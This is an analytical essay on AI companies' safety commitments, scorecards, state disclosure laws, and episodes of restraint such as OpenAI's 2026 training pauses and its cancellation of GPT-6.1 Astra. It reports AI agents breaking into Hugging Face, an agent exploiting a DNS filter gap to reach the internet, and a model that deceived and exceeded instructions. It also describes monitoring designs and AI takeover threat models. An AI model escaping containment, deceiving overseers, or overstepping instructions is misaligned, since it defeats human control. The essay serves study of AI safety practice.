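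The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which it had defined as the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so the public lost little information at first. But the company dropped an obligation it might soon have had to meet.

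Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to think better of it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it went ahead with a model. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. This is a reasonable defence of the new version, but in making it they concede the pessimists' main point, that competition made the old promise too hard to keep. Anthropic's own explanation describes something close to what Yudkowsky calls a bad equilibrium.

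Anthropic has sometimes been frank about its lapses. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a rule changed in this way was impractical or just inconvenient, and the company that runs the tests decides whether to change it.

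According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI made its main change, the provision about rivals' safeguards, ten months before Anthropic's version 3, so the retreat can't have caused it, but Anthropic's 2024 footnote may have set the example.

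### Disclosure, criteria and the raters' own views

All these ratings reward companies for publishing information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing a secretive company from a careless one, has to assume official reports are truthful, and cannot assess how well companies protect their weights. A company with excellent private security and few publications would score badly, while a company that published a good policy and quietly ignored it could score well until someone leaked this. Late or missing system cards also count against a company, even when it did the tests on time.

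Raters also choose the questions. The institute gives credit for answering its own questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. People disagree about whether companies should endorse that statement. The institute organized the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for regulation. The institute looked for reviewers without conflicts of interest, but settled opinions can influence grades too. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

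This affects the existential safety grades most. A reviewer who believes that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence has to give every company a bad grade, however well it behaves. The highest grade in that column, a D+, therefore partly reflects the pessimists' first premise, so they can't count it as independent evidence for their third, that the companies take too little care.

Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people grade Anthropic "on a curve". The reviewers had instructions to grade against fixed standards, and they gave Anthropic only a C+. No one has been able to check whether high marks on any of these scorecards make an AI catastrophe less likely, whereas aviation regulators can compare an airline's inspection results with its accidents.

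### Disclosure and audit laws in three states

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Three American states have begun to build one. The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) summarizes the main duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is small for companies of that size, at up to $1 million.

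Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Mandatory incident reports should help outsiders rely less on leaks and resignations, but only for events that meet the legal definition of an incident. California's definition did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies still write their own frameworks, so a law requiring them to publish one does not stop them from rewriting it when it becomes inconvenient.

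The audits could add more, because the index's reviewers found independent review missing almost everywhere. An auditor with access to internal records might learn why staff let a test continue after an alert, a question that OpenAI's outside investigators did not examine. How much the audits add will depend on what the auditors check. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that review does not judge whether the results were safe. If the Illinois audits work the same way, the companies with the least demanding rules will find them easiest to pass.

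## Evidence of caution

A company gives up more by delaying, limiting or cancelling a release than by publishing a policy, so these decisions are better evidence of care than most of the measures in the scorecards. The weight of each case depends on whether the company gave anything up, whether it acted before any harm occurred, whether outsiders can verify the restraint, and whether rivals gained. A company that holds back while its rivals pull ahead has made a real sacrifice, but it may not have made anyone safer.

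### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It immediately released a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

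GPT-2 was harmless by today's standards, and many researchers at the time thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy by August, using about $50,000 of computing power. The delay cost OpenAI almost nothing, because it had no product to sell. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment. The best argument for it is that a company should practice withholding safe models in case it later has to withhold a dangerous one.

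Anthropic probably gave up much more by holding Claude back in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in a market that Anthropic could have opened. Rumors that reached OpenAI's staff partly confirm that Anthropic had a chatbot, but the only evidence of why it waited is Anthropic's own account. The decision may not have made anyone safer either, since the rumors led OpenAI to hurry. During the same period, OpenAI was patient with a stronger model, GPT-4, which it spent about six months testing.

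### Precautions in 2025 and the limited release of Mythos

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had shown they were needed. The protections include classifiers, smaller models that read conversations and block dangerous answers. Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", that for some models the classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. The precaution did not delay Opus 4, and Anthropic had just narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 standard. But rivals did not exploit the extra cost. As Amodei's "race to the top" predicts, OpenAI put its own stricter biological safeguards on a new ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also without proof that they were necessary.

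OpenAI postponed publishing the weights of a model of its own that July because it wanted more safety tests first. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* noted that the Chinese company Moonshot had released a very large open model, Kimi K2, hours before OpenAI announced the delay. OpenAI used the time to train a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, which was the right test for a model it could never recall. It found that the copy stayed below its "high" threshold and published the weights on 5 August.

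In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access only to selected companies and other organizations, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. Anthropic held the model back before any known attack with it, and gave up the sales it could have made to everyone else. The decision also had some commercial benefits, because the selected organizations were potential customers and calling a model too dangerous for general release is good publicity for its maker. Those organizations could at least check whether Mythos found real flaws.

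### OpenAI's August pause and the delay of Astra

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, while staff strengthened the research systems and tested them by trying to break in. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

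Accounts of the pause differ on how much work stopped. Seetharaman wrote for Reuters that OpenAI had paused much of its model development, while OpenAI referred to "certain frontier training". Other research continued at full speed. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a new high in mid-August, the highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

OpenAI also slowed the development and release of its next model, Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards for such a model since April 2025, both during development and before release, so the delay followed a rule OpenAI had already written. A White House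 official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed the two-week pause and said the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 3 September it released Astra to a limited group, with ordinary paying customers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Astra reached its first customers less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

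The time seems to have led to safer behavior. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In the test, a model gets extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement on the behavior that caused the incident, although OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model might behave worse when it is not being tested.

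Anthropic did not join the pause. It had argued days before OpenAI's announcement that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, considered the pause a positive sign. She argued that a company should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety bar rather than commit to a fixed delay.

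### What monitoring costs

Monitoring is OpenAI's most lasting expense from the summer. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which study the model's reasoning and actions and can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model runs being monitored.

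The 20 percent is measured against the computing power used by the monitored runs, not OpenAI's total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. Monitoring would add 2 percent to OpenAI's total computing if the monitored runs used a tenth of it, and 10 percent if they used half. OpenAI says it will not pass the cost on to customers.

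Computing power was scarce, and every machine used for monitoring could have served customers instead. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But the same scarcity means a training pause costs less than it appears to, if the company can use some of the idle machines to answer paying users.

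OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company that has committed hundreds of billions to infrastructure. The new safeguards also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work that has nothing to do with security.

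### The September pause and the cancelled GPT-6.1

One of the new defenses soon failed. On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on domain name lookups, which turn a website's name into a network address, and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days.

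In August OpenAI had said its controls would keep a single compromised program or service from opening a way to the internet, but one gap in a filter did open one. OpenAI responded much better than in July, when it had restarted tests two days after its agents caused an outage. It also changed the design so that it no longer relied on the filter alone. Frontier training now runs without live internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

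During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Two weeks earlier, Altman had said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that the company must be willing to withhold a model if it could not make a convincing safety case.

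OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of caution at the company. OpenAI gave up a product because of bad results in tests before release, when the model had harmed nobody outside the company. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Still, OpenAI had launched three other GPT-6 models that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost only weeks. Customers also don't want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interest roughly matched its duty to be careful. The two might conflict over a model that is dangerous but pleasant to use.

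### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic founders among the first signatories. A copy of that day's list, saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Willison later put the total at 1,324.

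The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They were not defying their employers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies gave up very little through the signing. Even so, Mowshowitz, who is usually a harsh critic of the companies, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it noticeably raised his hope that humanity would survive.

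Amodei went further in September. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he said that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they used the time on alignment, it could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. A month earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause. The two positions are compatible if the main danger comes from later models and from rivals, but together they leave the company free to continue until others agree to slow down. The day after Amodei's remarks, Altman backed pacing AI development and accepted that it would have a downside, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

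In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws had already called on the companies to go beyond support and immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove their safeguards at each threshold. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

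In the most concrete joint promise so far, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The commitments are voluntary, and no company had to delay a model to agree to them.

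### How the cases compare

The answers to the four questions vary a good deal from case to case:

| Case | Cost to the company | Before or after harm | What outsiders can verify | Gain to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Almost none | Before | The whole staged release | Others could copy it within months |
| First Claude, 2022 | Probably an early lead in chatbots | Before | Rumors of the chatbot, but not the motive | Large, for OpenAI |
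| OpenAI's open model, 2025 | Under four weeks | Before | The delay and the published tests | Small at most |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Continuing cost of classifiers | Before | Whether the blocks work in use, but not the internal security | None apparent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Sales to the general public | Before any known attack | Selected users could test its abilities | Unclear |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, 2026 | Delays and lasting monitoring costs | After the Hugging Face break-in | Very little | Unclear; Anthropic did not pause |
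| Astra's delay, 2026 | Under four weeks | Before harm by Astra | The launch date and the notice to the White House | Unclear |
| September pause, 2026 | 11 days | After an agent reached the internet | Very little | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | One planned product | Before | The cancellation, but not the full test results | Unclear |

The main weakness of this evidence is that it is hard to verify. Outsiders can see that a product is late or missing, but a pause in training happens inside the company. For OpenAI's two pauses, the public depends on OpenAI's description of what stopped. Auditors with access to the records of training runs could check that description quite easily.

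Rivals clearly gained from a delay only in 2022. The later delays were probably too short to change anyone's position much, and by 2026 the leading companies were all limiting some releases. This weakens the companies' usual argument that they can't hold back without losing ground to rivals, at least for delays of a few weeks. No company has tried waiting a year, so the effect of a delay that long is unknown.

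### The pessimists' reply

Pessimists can answer that most of this restraint was brief or followed an incident, and that no company has stopped. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 totaled 25 days, whereas Amodei thought that greatly reducing the risk would take an extra year or two. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute saying that more is needed than "a unilateral temporary pause". When Astra approached the highest threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, the company began rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as part of a broader tightening of standards, but Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, so critics have reason to wait for the new text before accepting that.

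The companies' defenders can reply that careful organizations learn from warnings, as an airline does when it grounds planes after finding a crack. In June, OpenAI staff let a suspicious test continue, but in September the company stopped most work on its best models. A short pause can also be enough if the problem is a gap in a filter.

This reply is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI is careless by ordinary standards and cannot learn, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the decisive failure to allow no second attempt. The cases that matter to them are those in which a company held back a valuable model before anything had gone wrong. Mythos Preview, Astra's delay and GPT-6.1 Astra all fit that description to some degree, and in each case the company acted on its own tests. But in each case the company also released the model more widely or released a successor within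 months, or kept selling its other models. No frontier company is yet known to have given up a model it had no prospect of fixing soon.

No company has stopped, but this is weaker evidence of inadequate care than it seems, because anyone who thinks every company must stop will count each launch as a failure of care, however carefully the company prepared it. Someone who thinks the risk is serious but manageable would expect a careful company to do roughly what OpenAI did in September, and would ask why it had not done so in June.

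### Restraint that makes no news

A list of public episodes probably undercounts caution, because a company that cancels a risky project usually has nothing to show reporters, whereas a chatbot's insults can be captured in screenshots. The Wall Street Journal revealed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it, and Anthropic did not explain its 2022 decision until the following year. Other cases have probably never become public.

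Companies also have reasons to advertise their caution. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and OpenAI was facing senators' questions about its agents. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI's effort was legitimate, and that without a pause even more of its researchers would leave. A pause made partly to keep staff can still make a company safer, but the company may stop pausing once its staff are content.

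Motives are often mixed in smaller decisions too. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that the age checks made too many errors, that advisers feared the chatbot could become a "suicide coach", and that the company was also moving away from such consumer products. Meta had released romantic chatbots for teenagers despite similar objections from its staff.

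OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can block models like Astra before its own staff use them, as it explained when it released GPT-6 Astra. If the evaluation works as intended, the public may never hear of the models it blocks. The public also may not hear of models that managers approve despite a bad result, unless an auditor has the right to inspect the results and publish them.

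## How much a list of episodes can prove

Some of companies' failures and acts of restraint are more likely to become public than others, so the known episodes are not a random sample. A list of them can still be good evidence of poor care, though it is usually weaker evidence than its length suggests. Inferring near-certain catastrophe from poor care requires a separate argument.

### Likelihood ratios

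Suppose a careful AI company has a 20 percent chance of losing a prominent safety researcher in a given year, and a company with inadequate care has a 30 percent chance. A resignation is then 1.5 times as likely at the careless company. This likelihood ratio determines how far a resignation should change anyone's belief that a company's care is inadequate. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new ones. Someone who began at even odds (1 to 1, or 50 percent) would move to 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent.

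Ten episodes of this strength would take the same person to about 58 to 1, or 98 percent, because 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. This works only if the episodes are independent, meaning that at a company with a given level of care, one episode doesn't make another more likely. If shared causes make the ten worth only three independent ones, the odds are 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent. The starting point matters too:

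| Belief in inadequate care at the start | After ten independent episodes | If the ten are worth only three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 94 percent | 46 percent |
| 50 percent | 98 percent | 77 percent |
| 80 percent | More than 99 percent | 93 percent |

Episodes on real lists overlap considerably. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, big waves of online activity in June and attacks on other companies in July. Most of this came from one company's agents, which it had trained in similar ways and was not monitoring properly, though a list could count it as three episodes. The testimony against Sam Altman overlaps too, because Mira Murati supplied most of the evidence in Ilya Sutskever's memo.

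The figure of 1.5 is invented, and real episodes vary widely. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter contained no verifiable claim about Anthropic, so its ratio is probably close to 1. A careful company would hardly ever threaten to take back equity from departing staff who refused to promise silence, so OpenAI's exit agreements might have a ratio of 5, equivalent to about four ordinary resignations. Precautions also belong in the calculation, with ratios below 1, but critics who list only failures leave them out. If a careful company is twice as likely as a careless one to cancel a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancellation halves the odds and offsets nearly two of the resignations.

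### Choosing the worst cases

If two companies each make 1,000 decisions affecting safety, and one gets 1 percent wrong while the other gets 5 percent wrong, they will have about 10 and 50 failures. A critic who lists each company's ten worst failures will produce two lists of the same length, even though one company fails five times as often.

The severity of cases still helps distinguish the companies. If one failure in ten is serious, the first company will have about one serious failure and the second about five, so the second company's ten worst will look worse. The severity of the cases is therefore more informative than the number a critic has found.

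A random sample would be much better evidence. If an auditor picked 100 decisions at random and found five failures, that result would be about 62 times as likely at the worse company. Those five failures would be slightly stronger evidence than all ten independent episodes in the first example. If the auditor found only one failure, that result would be about 12 times as likely at the better company. No outsider has had the records to draw such a sample at an AI company.

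Choosing cases by their result can also hide a danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers debated whether cold weather made damage to the rocket's rubber seals more likely. Earlier flights with damaged seals had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The pattern became visible only when the presidential commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage. All four launches at 63 degrees or below had damaged the seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. Challenger launched in far colder weather than any earlier flight. Almost nobody outside the AI companies studies their uneventful releases, so a list of episodes can hide a similar pattern.

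### News, hindsight and secrecy

Reporters have little reason to cover a release that went well, and they often choose the most alarming version of a story. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), for example, covers a lecture that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave in Toronto in November 2026. Its subtitle says that according to a top researcher, AI "will probably kill most of us", but the remarks it quotes are less certain. Christiano put an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover.

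Counting episodes would be a poor way to rank OpenAI and Google DeepMind on care. OpenAI appears in far more of them than any other company. It may be more careless than some, but it also has the best-known chatbot and many former employees willing to talk, and Elon Musk's lawsuit forced its leaders to testify. Google DeepMind hardly appears at all, yet the reviewers for the AI Safety Index graded it below OpenAI.

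Knowing how a story ended also changes how people judge the decisions in it. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them an ending, which was not always the true one. People who heard an ending rated it as more likely than people who heard none did, and they mostly did not notice its influence. Readers who know that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face will similarly find the alert of 27 June more obvious than it was to the staff on call.

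Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found a related error, called outcome bias. In one of their cases, a surgeon decided to perform a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. People judged the decision to be worse when they read that the patient had died, although the surgeon had the same information whether the patient lived or died. Outcome bias can also make a company's decision look better than it was. GPT-4 turned out to be fairly harmless, so testing it in India without the safety board's approval now looks like a minor lapse. But nobody had established that it was harmless when the test began.

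Other distortions make the companies look better than they are. OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed secret for more than a year, and until May 2024 its exit agreements discouraged former employees from describing what they had seen. A near miss leaves no victim to complain, so outsiders learn of it only if the company chooses to tell them. Outsiders who have been able to look inside have usually found more than the company had announced, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's agents. But they mostly looked where something had already gone wrong, so their findings can't be generalized to everything else a company does.

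These distortions probably make chatbots seem to misbehave in conversation more often than they do, and make security and internal testing look better than they are, because failures there are easier to hide. Those two areas matter much more to catastrophic risk, so a complete record could easily look worse than the public one in the areas that pessimists care about most.

### How airlines and nuclear plants count near misses

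In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew on the same approach had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it roughly 100,000 reports a year about mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots report to an agency that cannot punish them.

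The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but the company had not done so by March 1979, when the same sequence led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants must now report specified events to the regulator, the most urgent within an hour. The industry also founded an institute to inspect plants and share lessons among them.

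Aviation regulators can turn incident counts into base rates because they know how many flights took place. The AI companies have not published the number of agent runs, which would be needed to turn METR's 44 documented incidents into a rate. The alert that OpenAI's staff misjudged in June 2026 would be weaker evidence of inadequate care if they had handled hundreds of similar alerts correctly that month than if it had been the only serious one. Scorecards can't supply the missing rates because they mostly measure published policies.

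A rising number of reports can be good news. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared hospital units and expected the better-led teams to make fewer medication errors. They had more errors on record, apparently because their nurses felt safe admitting mistakes. If one company reports half of its 20 near misses and another reports a tenth of its 50, the first will publish 10 and the second 5, so the second will look twice as safe going by the count alone.

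Critics get much of what they now use against OpenAI from the company's own technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The criticism is fair, because the facts are bad. But if critics treat every disclosure as further proof of carelessness, companies have a reason to disclose less. The law could reduce that incentive by requiring all AI companies to report incidents, as it does for nuclear plants.

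### Accidents in well-run organizations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger decision for years and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the usual story that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. The seals had shown unexpected damage on earlier flights, and each time engineers had analyzed it, judged the risk acceptable and seen the next shuttle return safely. They came to expect damage that had once been a warning, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

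Vaughan's account of normalization fits part of the AI record. OpenAI's staff may have mistaken a real escape for a normal result of a hacking test, and one employee said there had been related incidents before. Normalization does not require bad people, so David Robinson's praise for his colleagues at OpenAI is compatible with his criticism of its culture. A single incident can only suggest normalization. Confirming it would take internal records covering a long period, as it did at NASA.

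Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought that adding safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. If he is right and AI systems are like this, an accident is weak evidence of carelessness, because careful companies would have accidents too. This gives the companies little defense, since Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence.

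Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached more hopeful results in the 1980s by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which had far fewer accidents than such dangerous work seemed likely to cause. Staff in these high-reliability organizations constantly look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank. OpenAI did not meet that standard in July 2026, when its response leaders restarted tests without understanding what colleagues already knew about the agents' messages.

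The two schools disagree about how well good organization can prevent accidents. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, examined the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found so many close calls that he sided mostly with Perrow. Even the hopeful research may not apply to AI. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft repeatedly and knows what a correct landing looks like. An AI company trains a new system every few months and often can't specify what it should do in every situation. The research is still a useful guide to ordinary care, because a company could adopt most of these habits now.

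### If one careless company is enough

Pessimists have a good answer to complaints about unfair samples. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about what happens if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reports their view that one model escaping human control is enough to end humanity, so even Safe Superintelligence should shut down. A critic who accepts this needs to show only that one company is careless, not that the typical company is.

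Arithmetic supports, up to a point, the claim that safety depends on the worst company able to build the dangerous system. Suppose that four companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 50 percent chance, all independent. The average is about 11 percent, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 52 percent, nearly all of it due to the fifth company. The care taken by the other four does little to reduce that risk.

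A careless company that is far from building a superintelligence adds little to this particular danger until it catches up, and by then more careful companies may have strong systems of their own. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that well-aligned AI could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow. Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no company will have a well-aligned system by then, so the disagreement depends on how hard alignment is.

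The kind of carelessness also matters. xAI's carelessness about images that harmed real people makes it more plausible that the company would be careless about controlling a very capable model, but these are different failures. The argument also assumes that a single failure can't be repaired. If people can contain and correct most failures, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke in, then the number of careless companies and how often they fail matter again.

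If we accept the argument, most of the list is unnecessary. One well-documented example of a careless company near the frontier would be enough, and a tenth story about OpenAI would add very little to the ninth. Reforming one company, however thoroughly, would also be an insufficient remedy, because the danger from the others would remain.

### From poor care to near-certain catastrophe

Yudkowsky was close to certain before nearly all of these episodes. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) quotes his April 2022 post predicting that humanity would not solve alignment, "or even try very hard". Galactica, Sydney and the OpenAI board crisis all came later. The episodes can't be the reason for his confidence, but they can test his prediction that humanity would not try very hard. That prediction has held up fairly well for the years to 2025. It looks less secure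 after OpenAI's training pauses and new monitoring in 2026, but "very hard" is too vague to settle whether it was right.

The ten independent episodes gave a 98 percent chance of inadequate care. For the chance of catastrophe to reach 90 percent, inadequate care would have to lead to catastrophe about nine times in ten. If overlap cuts the first figure to 77 percent, then even if inadequate care always led to catastrophe, adequate care would also have to lead to it more than half the time. The episodes contain almost no information about either rate. Both rates depend on how hard alignment is and how much warning people get. MIRI's own forecast is also conditional. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding, and adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

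Christiano is a useful critic of this step because he shares much of Yudkowsky's low opinion of institutions. In his 2022 essay he agreed that the world might well respond to a recognized AI danger "in a totally unproductive way". In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge of this size, but COVID lowered his confidence. He also accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try.

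Christiano argued that researchers can still learn something before that try. They can study small-scale versions of alignment failures, including deliberate deception, and measure whether they understand a model's inner workings. But a company can sell a useful product without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to do the research. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has much less effect on the scientific one. Yudkowsky's near-certainty requires both problems to be close to hopeless, and the episodes are evidence mainly about the institutional one.

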